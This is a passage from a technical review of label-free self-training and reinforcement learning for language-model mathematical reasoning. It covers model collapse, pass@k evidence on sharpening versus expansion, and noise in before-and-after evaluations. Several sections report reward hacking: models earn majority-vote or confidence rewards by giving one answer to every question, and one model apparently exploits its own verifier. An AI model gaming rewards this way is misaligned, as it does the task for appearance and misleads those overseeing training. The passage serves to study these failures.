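To see whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the most confident sample was usually correct, as expected from the theory.

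Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right every time. But these were the two problems whose answers had also become right when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so improvement after training on wrong answers doesn't show that the reward carried useful information.

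### Small sets of questions and other remedies

Whether the model collapses depends heavily on the number of training questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. The model did not collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, which helps explain why TTRL, which used small test sets, reported good results.

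They attribute this to local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that the 512-problem run moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as the 32-problem run. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time, and the updates stop. On a large set, there are always questions on which the model's samples disagree, so it can still gain reward from a shortcut that makes them agree. The two explanations are compatible, since updates that stop early can't move the model far.

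Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. So stability on a small set is not evidence that the model has learned the right answers to those problems.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first is to stop training at the peak, which they located with a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO. This works, but someone has to supply those labels, so the loop is no longer fully closed. The second is to take all the votes once from the base model and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model can no longer get a high reward by giving every question the same answer, because the fixed labels differ from question to question. The third is to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest agreement. This avoided collapse for three passes through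 the data and brought accuracy close to that of oracle-supervised training on the full set. It needs no answer key, but it leaves out the hard problems, where new ability would be most valuable.

### The step of collapse as a forecast

Some models train much longer than others before failing. In He and colleagues' tests on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end.

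He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to forecast how much it would gain from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They define this as the step at which fewer than 1% of the self-made rewards agree with the true ones. Agreement can fall that low because a collapsed model gives the same wrong answer to every problem, so every solution earns a 1 where it should earn a 0. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more, and the collapse step predicted gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Training all seven models on correct answers took 5.6 times as many tokens as the test.

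The correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups, because in the fast version of the test three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195. Within families, larger models collapsed sooner, for example Qwen3-4B before Qwen3-1.7B, which seems to conflict with the idea that lasting longer indicates a better starting point. Measuring agreement with the true rewards, as the researchers define it, also requires correct answers, although they say the test needs none.

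### Newer methods said to be more stable

Several methods try to make the reward harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on a reworded version of each question. When Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base were trained on MATH, its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check solutions, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. This remedy is plausible, but some of the information about correctness then comes from outside the model.

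Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the structure of the reasoning and ignore the final answer. A separate embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, helps to group similar reasoning steps. Each group becomes a point in a network, with a link between two groups if a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

½ · C + 1 / (1 + L),

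where C (unrelated to coverage) measures how often a group's neighbours are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between groups. In earlier research, networks with high C and low L tended to accompany correct reasoning.

Wang and colleagues' method, trained on old AIME problems, raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%. TTRL reached 71.1% and training on correct answers 71.7%, so the differences between methods are small. As evidence of stability, Wang and colleagues show that their model stayed closer to its starting point than the others and kept its choice of tokens more varied.

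That is weak evidence about collapse. By their description, one of the two mathematics runs lasted only about 50 updates (15 passes over 933 problems in batches of 256), whereas the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues observed came after hundreds. A model could also learn to produce well-connected reasoning that is wrong, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can in principle be exploited. The conditions under which training without labels works are still "unsettled", according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

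### Is self-verification different?

He and colleagues divide rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's agreement or confidence, and external ones, which come from outside data or from a check that is easier than the task. Running code against tests is a clear example of an external reward, because its reliability doesn't change when the model does. They also count self-verification as external, and they expect external rewards to scale further than intrinsic ones.

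He and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3 × 7 + 5 is a solution for the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26. An expression can take a long search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base wrote expressions for 4,000 training puzzles and then judged them, using a prompt that listed what to check. Both models became more accurate on new puzzles than when they were trained with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, which the researchers interpret as the model trying to exploit its own verifier. The accuracy of the rewards then recovered, and the share of correct expressions kept rising.

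The classification is hard to defend because the verifier is the model being trained, which makes the loop closed. Unlike a program, this verifier can get worse during training. The results also depended on the verifier's skill. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

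The longer-lasting gains are better explained by what the reward measures. Majority vote and confidence depend on how the model behaves, so it can earn those rewards by giving the same answer to every question. A verifier's verdict depends on whether a given expression reaches its target, so repeating one answer earns a reward only if the verifier accepts it. The advantage of using verdicts should therefore be greatest where the model can check answers reliably, and smaller on tasks such as factual questions.

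It is unclear how reliable the verifier remained on Countdown. After the recovery, its rewards were correct a little more than half the time, but a verifier that approved every answer would be right about as often once the model solved half the puzzles. The verifier can't have approved every answer throughout, because equal rewards would have stopped the model from updating, but it may have approved many wrong ones. The comparison also omits majority vote, which lasted longer than average log-probability in He and colleagues' own mathematics runs.

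## Does training make new problems solvable, or make old successes more frequent?

Sharpening can greatly raise a model's accuracy without making any new problem solvable. Expansion would be a stronger result, with the trained model solving problems its base model did not solve within a stated number of samples. A score based on one answer per question can't distinguish the two, so researchers take many samples from both models and plot pass@k against k.

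Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After training, the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half never. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%. The base model overtakes it at 35 samples per problem. When pass@k curves cross like this, training has made some successes more frequent and others rarer.

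Testing a model on a finite number of samples can't prove that it would never solve a problem. If n independent samples all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1.2% for 256 samples and 0.04% for 8,192. A language model also gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. We can therefore only call a problem unsolvable for a model within a given number of samples.

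### What this evidence can say about closed loops

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards, which gives the model more information than it would have in a closed loop. An answer key can identify rare correct solutions that a majority vote would discard. If every sample is wrong, the answer key gives them all the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, but a majority vote still rewards the most common answer, so the model learns a mistake.

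If training on correct answers doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve, a closed loop on the same problems probably won't either, and it may lose more of the rare successes. This isn't certain, because an update on one problem can also change the answers to others. Expansion with an answer key doesn't imply that a closed loop would produce it too, because the key may have supplied the information that the loop lacks.

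### Where the curves cross

The current debate largely began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, they compared five models with versions that other groups had trained on correct answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per mathematics problem. They made similar comparisons for programming (7 and 14 billion parameters) and for mathematics with images (7 billion).

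The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems and free-form answers, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, the trained model led by nearly 30 points with one sample but also fell behind as the number of samples grew. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

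Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tracked one run that used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows that run's scores on 821 similar problems held back from training and on 500 MATH problems.

| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
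| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. After that, pass@1 on the competition problems rose 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. Gains in pass@1 therefore don't automatically bring losses in pass@256. When the researchers tried six algorithms, pass@256 on the competition problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and all six runs finished slightly above the base model on MATH.

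The trained model's less varied output explains part of its lower pass@k. When the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

The researchers conclude that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths that the trained model uses. The evidence for this stronger claim is thin. They measured the probability that the base model assigns to each token in the trained model's solutions, and found the solutions typical of the base model's own output. But they tested only two AIME problems, with 16 of the trained model's solutions for each. The result also provides little evidence about the cases that matter most, where the trained model succeeds and the base model doesn't.

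### Lucky guesses and correct reasoning

The base model's lead at large k could also come from guessing. On AIME, a program that picked one of the 1,000 possible answers at random would have a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. A base model whose wrong answers are more varied could overtake its trained version without solving more problems by reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked this by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves behaved the same way on programming problems, and guessing doesn't easily explain that result because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

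Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a measure that counts a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times.

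On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, but it stayed clearly behind up to 1,024 samples when the reasoning also had to be correct. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training cutoff. The benefit of training was less clear on MATH and AMC 2023, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries, and there was no benefit on Minerva.

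Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, g the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and h the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is pg + (1 − p)h. On average, sound solutions earn (1 − p)(g − h) more than this, and faulty ones earn p(g − h) less. For example, if p is 30%, g is 90% and h is 20%, the average reward is 0.41. Sound solutions earn 0.49 more and faulty ones 0.21 less. Training favors solutions that earn more than the average, so it makes sound reasoning more common whenever g exceeds h.

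But this works only if p is above zero, since a model that never reasons soundly about a problem has no sound solution for training to reinforce. The theorem therefore describes sharpening towards good reasoning. The evidence for expansion is the lasting difference on AIME, which depends on the judge's verdicts. The judge assessed whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected some terse but valid solutions from the base model. The researchers checked some verdicts by hand and combined repeated verdicts in three ways. Their result is still hard to compare with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which cover only a few problems and smaller models.

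Reasoning can also look correct without having produced the answer. To test this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check, and rewarded it for correct answers. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the written reasoning mattered less to the answer after training. Where it ended up mattering very little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. The reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

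### Can reweighting reach a new solution?

The theoretical case against expansion is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions the model already produces. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work out what this implies. Suppose an ideal update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by m. A success rate of s then becomes

new rate = ms / (1 − s + ms).

With m = 100, a success rate of 2% on a problem rises to 67%, a rate of 0.01% rises to 1%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. For the problem that starts at 0.01%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 92%. A study that drew 256 samples would probably count this as expansion, even though the update only reweighted solutions the model could already produce.

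In this idealised setting, the update raises the success rate on every problem the model can solve at all, so pass@k can't fall for any k. The theory therefore can't explain why base models overtake trained ones. The likely causes are features of real training that the theory leaves out. Real training draws only a few samples per problem, so it will almost never find and reward a very rare solution, and updates on other problems can make that solution rarer still.

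### Longer training

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can produce strategies that the base model doesn't find even with extensive sampling, if training lasts long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and Diao's team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. During training, they penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer version. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a longer run of more than 3,000 steps across five subject areas, with continued gains in both pass@1 and pass@k.

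Wu and colleagues tested both versions and several other models, and compared the results question by question because an average can hide gains and losses. For most models, they drew between 1,024 and 8,192 samples per question on tests of mathematics, science, programming, language tasks and factual knowledge. For OLMo-2, they drew 256 samples per question and used only mathematics tests.

| Trained model (parameters) | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
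|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5 billion) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance could explain gaining 16 and losing 23, but not gaining 48 and losing 175. Before training, the models probably solved some of the lost problems by lucky guesses, especially on AIME, where 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. Guessing is a less likely explanation on Minerva, where ProRL v1 lost 22 problems and gained none, or on one set of programming problems, where it lost 21 and gained 10.

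The case for expansion is stronger on some of the puzzles in Reasoning Gym. In a graph-colouring task with 20 points, ProRL v1 solved 88% of puzzles with one sample and all of them with eight. The base model solved none with one sample and 90% with 4,096. On a task called BoxNet, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% at 16,384 samples. On other tasks, ProRL ended up behind. It solved 28% of leg-counting puzzles with one sample, compared with 4% for the base model, but at 1,024 samples the base model led by 40% to 30%.

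ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and the base model had not, so part of its lead could have come from knowing the required answer format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before grading them, which makes format less likely to explain the whole lead. The results support a limited version of the claim in *ProRL*, that long training can expand what a model solves on particular tasks, at least within thousands of samples. Across broader tests, the same models lost more than they gained.

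A further experiment suggests that the narrowing comes from the training method rather than the problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning on correct answers. With 256 samples per problem, the fine-tuned model matched or beat the base model on all six mathematics tests, while the reinforcement-learning version fell behind the base model on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning version scored higher with one sample, at 40.8% against 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 samples, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning version 55.2%. In fine-tuning, the model can learn from every step of a worked solution, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns only from whether its own solutions ended in the right answer.

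### A test made of problems the base model failed

Base models now solve so many standard problems within 1,024 samples that few remain for training to make solvable. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test from problems that base models fail. They started with 53,682 problems from two collections of competition mathematics and kept 34,515 after removing multiple-choice questions, questions that depended on pictures, and others with answers that are hard to grade automatically.

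They then kept only problems that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve in 16 tries, and randomly sampled from these. To remove questions with wrong answer keys, they required at least one of two stronger OpenAI models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5 mini, to reach the listed answer within two tries. They also removed any that appeared in a standard test, which left 184 problems.

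Finally, they gave each problem to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and drew 1,024 samples from each. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed, and 41 that all 11 base models failed. The 181 were not especially hard by human standards. GPT-5 was asked to estimate their difficulty for people, and its median rating was 4 out of 10.

To measure expansion, the researchers take the problems a base model failed and count how many its trained version solves within 1,024 samples.

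| Base model | Trained model | Training | Solved, of those the base model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 6 of 115 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | ProRL v1 | Reinforcement learning | 9 of 115 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | ProRL v2 | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 115 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 21 of 99 | 21% |
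| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 66 of 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 77 of 116 | 66% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork-OR1-7B did better than the smaller models because its training encouraged more varied answers. That is plausible, but Skywork-OR1-7B also has a larger base model and a different training recipe. ProRL v2, which was trained for longer than v1, solved only two more problems, too few to show that longer training helped.

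An expansion rate on this test counts gains but not losses, because the base model scores zero by construction and its trained version can't do worse. The 21% for Skywork-OR1-7B is therefore consistent with the broader comparison, in which the same model gained 26 problems and lost 86. Some of the gains will also be noise, because a model that failed a problem 1,024 times may solve it when sampled again.

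The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the distilled Qwen3 models is not like for like. Those models learned from a stronger model's solutions, which gave them information that reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't supply. They also started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet had this distillation, while the base models in the reinforcement learning rows had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 and so had much of the gain that distillation can bring. The models differed in their training data, and each was tested on its own set of failed problems.

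Yue and colleagues made a closer comparison using two trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples, but the version trained by reinforcement learning did not. The two versions also differed in the amount and kind of training, but the result makes it more likely that DeepSeek-R1's solutions caused much of the increase in solvable problems.

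### A small amount of outside help

If a model fails a problem in every sample, it learns nothing about that problem from a reward for correct answers. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to address this with a few worked solutions from a teacher model. They ran three rounds of training on each of five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

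In each round, the researchers first drew 256 samples per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a range of problems, including some the model could already solve, so that there were successes to reward.

Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately, and the trained models solved 226 of them. Total failures fell to 350, so the trained models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved. The gains were much larger than the losses, unlike in the comparisons by Wu and colleagues.

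These numbers should be treated with some caution. For three of the five models, the reported percentages don't match the counts of failed problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the count is 86, but the percentages imply 53. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems with one sample, although Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge competition solutions. It may have run out of tokens or failed to mark its answers properly. If so, part of its improvement came from learning to finish its answers or mark them correctly.

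The method is also not a closed loop, because it uses both an answer key and a teacher. Its results suggest that a small amount of well-chosen outside information can help a lot. But Cai and colleagues do not report results for the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Do these findings apply to frontier models?

The models in these studies have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems. In the question-by-question comparisons, ProRL v2 lost about 7% of its base model's successes, while the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. Larger models may lose less, but the two larger models also had different training recipes and stronger starting points.

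The closest test so far to one on a frontier model was a preliminary experiment with Magistral Medium, which Mistral AI trained from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone. It showed the same pattern as in smaller models. But Magistral Medium dates from June 2025, and frontier models have advanced a great deal since then. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, more training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

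Frontier models also work on much longer tasks, where the difference between sharpening and expansion is less clear. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. If errors are independent, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, it completes the proof 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the result would count as expansion in every study described here. Wu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead. A closed loop could in principle gain in the same way, provided the model can tell good steps from bad ones.

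When a frontier system proves a previously unproved theorem, it has solved a new problem, but the proof alone doesn't show whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a long search at answer time. Separating these would require giving the base model the same problem and a comparable amount of computation. None of the studies above runs this test on a previously unproved theorem, and outside researchers can't run it when the developer keeps the base model private.

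## How much improvement does an untrained model appear to show?

The question-by-question comparisons in the previous section count the problems a model gained and lost through training. Each count is a difference between two estimates that would change with new samples, so some problems would appear gained or lost even without training. In *Phantom Gains* (August 2026), Xu and colleagues measured how many by putting an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained copies. On the usual measure of newly solvable problems, the untrained copy scored about as high as most of the self-trained ones.

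### How the comparison works

Three of the training methods used the model's own solutions. STaR kept solutions that matched the answer key. A second method fine-tuned the model on solutions that agreed with the majority vote among eight solutions. A third used the same vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, as TTRL does. A fourth method, included for comparison, fine-tuned the model on solutions with correct answers from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. Each method trained the model for three rounds of 256 problems, none of which appeared in the tests. Training changed only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the original network.

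After each round, the researchers drew 128 samples per test problem and calculated the share that were correct. They called a problem solved at the start if this solve rate was at least 50%. To change status later, a problem had to reach about 59% or fall below about 41%. This margin is two standard errors on each side, so a problem near 50% rarely switches by chance. They then calculated

corruption-to-learning ratio = problems lost / problems gained,

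where a lost problem was solved at the start but not at the end, and a gained problem the reverse. A ratio above 1 means that the model lost more problems than it gained, which can happen even when its average accuracy rises.

The researchers used three tests because a model can stop solving only problems it already solves, and can show new ability only on problems it doesn't. The untrained model solved about 170 of 200 MATH problems, which left room for losses but little for new ability. It solved only eight of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The third test used 1,163 MATH problems that the model solved roughly half the time, because both gains and losses are easiest to see on such problems.

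### One answer per problem

Many evaluations compare a single greedy answer from before training with one from after. Xu and colleagues took two greedy answers to each of the 200 MATH problems from the frozen copy, which received no training. Nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, a ratio of 1.5 that would wrongly suggest training had done more harm than good. When they compared solve rates from 128 samples instead, one problem was lost and none were gained.

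Greedy decoding was a poor measure of the model's ability on these problems. One problem counted as lost although the model solved it 89.8% of the time in both evaluations. Another counted as gained although its solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%. Of the 1,163 problems in the larger set, 18.9% changed status when judged by greedy decoding, compared with 0.8% when judged by solve rate.

Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should not. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together affects the order of the additions, and a tiny difference in the totals can change which of two almost equally probable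 tokens the model picks. The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation on their 200 MATH problems. Sixteen verdicts changed between two greedy runs when 64 requests ran at once, but only four changed when requests ran one at a time. Other customers' requests on the same hosted service may have caused those four changes.

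The problem can be much larger for models that reason at length, because they have more chances to diverge. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the AIME 2024 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter solutions. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on this test. A gain of several points on a single greedy run of AIME could therefore come from a change in hardware or batch size alone.

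When Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generation took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this method works on one type of processor, but that results can still differ between types.

Averaging over many samples is a better way to deal with noise in the before-and-after comparison than reproducible decoding, which would remove the noise only from the untrained control. A frozen copy would show no changes, but even useless training alters the weights slightly and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The trained model's gains and losses would therefore stay as noisy as before.

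### Problems that look newly solvable

A problem usually counts toward expansion if the model failed it in every sample before training and solves it in at least one sample afterward. The frozen copy failed 25 of the 60 AIME problems in all 128 samples of its first evaluation. In its second, it solved seven of those 25 at least once, an expansion rate of 28% without any training.

Each of the seven problems had exactly one correct sample. One of these problems asks for the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. In the wrong solution the researchers present as typical, the model counted 30,240 suitable subsets instead of 27,904. It also left out the empty set, so it divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768. One of the second 128 samples got both numbers right.

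An untrained model can appear to improve simply because it is sampled again. If it solves a problem 0.5% of the time, the chance that it fails 128 times in a row is 0.995^128, or about 53%. After those failures, it still has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128 samples. The chance that it fails the first evaluation and passes the second is therefore about one in four. For a problem it solves 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in the second 128 samples is 12%.

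Drawing more samples causes the same difficulty for problems that the model solves less often. With 1,024 samples per evaluation, a problem that it solves 0.06% of the time behaves almost exactly like the 0.5% problem does with 128.

One correction is to require at least two correct samples after training. This removed all seven false expansions, but Xu and colleagues had more data to check it against. Every training run starts with an evaluation of the same untrained model, which gave them eleven evaluations on AIME and 110 ordered pairs to compare.

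| Correct samples required | Frozen, first comparison | Frozen, all 110 comparisons | Trained on own majority vote | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

The 4.8% for majority-vote training under the two-sample rule is one problem out of 21, and untrained copies did slightly better on average. Judged against the first frozen comparison alone, it would look like real expansion. The researchers list relying on a single control measurement as a separate failure, because that measurement is also noisy. Even four evaluations of the untrained model are too few, since the false expansion rate under the two-sample rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four they chose.

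This matters for benchmarks made of problems that a model has failed. In MATH-Beyond, for example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored each base model at zero on the problems it had failed. The number it would solve with 1,024 new samples depends on how many of them it has about a one in 1,000 chance of solving per sample, which can't be determined from the AIME results. The expansion rates of 5–10% for the 1.5-billion-parameter models are small enough that noise could account for much of them. The rates of 59% and 66% after distillation are much harder to explain by noise.

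The remedy is to choose the problems with one set of samples and measure the baseline with another. Xu and colleagues did this for their 1,163 problems, using eight samples per problem for the selection and 128 new ones for the baseline.

Noise distorts a comparison less when both models are scored by the same rule, because it adds to both gains and losses. The question-by-question results for ProRL v2, which gained 48 problems and lost 175, still point to a net loss, although some of the gains and a similar number of the losses may be false.

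### The same method with different random seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the adapter's initial values and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Xu and colleagues trained with three seeds per method and compared the results on the same 175 problems.

| Method | Seed | Gained | Lost | Ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
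| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 | 0.70 | +5.6 |
| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 | 0.74 | +5.6 |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 | +6.9 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | +4.0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 | −2.8 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 | −1.0 |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that majority-vote training helps, but running only seed 1 would lead to the conclusion that it harms. The usual error bars don't include this variation between seeds. For the first majority-vote run on all 1,163 problems, resampling the problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for the ratio. Across the three seeds, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, a range about three times as wide.

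Reinforcement learning on the majority vote was even less stable. In all three runs with the harder AIME set-up, the model ended up repeating itself until it reached the token limit. With one seed, every answer was cut off after one round of training. With another, 95.6% of answers were cut off after two rounds, and with the third, 76.4% were cut off after three. The signals a developer could watch during training did not help predict these failures. In the run that failed after two rounds, the votes on the training problems had just become more unanimous, and their accuracy had risen from 77.9% to 85.1%.

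That same run had raised AIME accuracy from 18.3% to 29.5% after its first round, nearly matching distillation's result, even though 47% of its answers were already being cut off. It is unclear whether the rise came from problems the model had rarely solved before. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that results from the final checkpoint may understate what this kind of training can do.

### Token limits and small samples

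A fixed token limit can make a good method look harmful. On the 1,163 problems, the distilled model appeared to lose the ability to solve 177 and gain the ability to solve 161, the worst ratio of gains to losses among the three methods tested there. But distillation had also trained it to write long answers like its teacher's. After the first round, 65.3% of its answers hit the 2,048-token limit, up from 16.5% before training, and grading counts cut-off answers as wrong.

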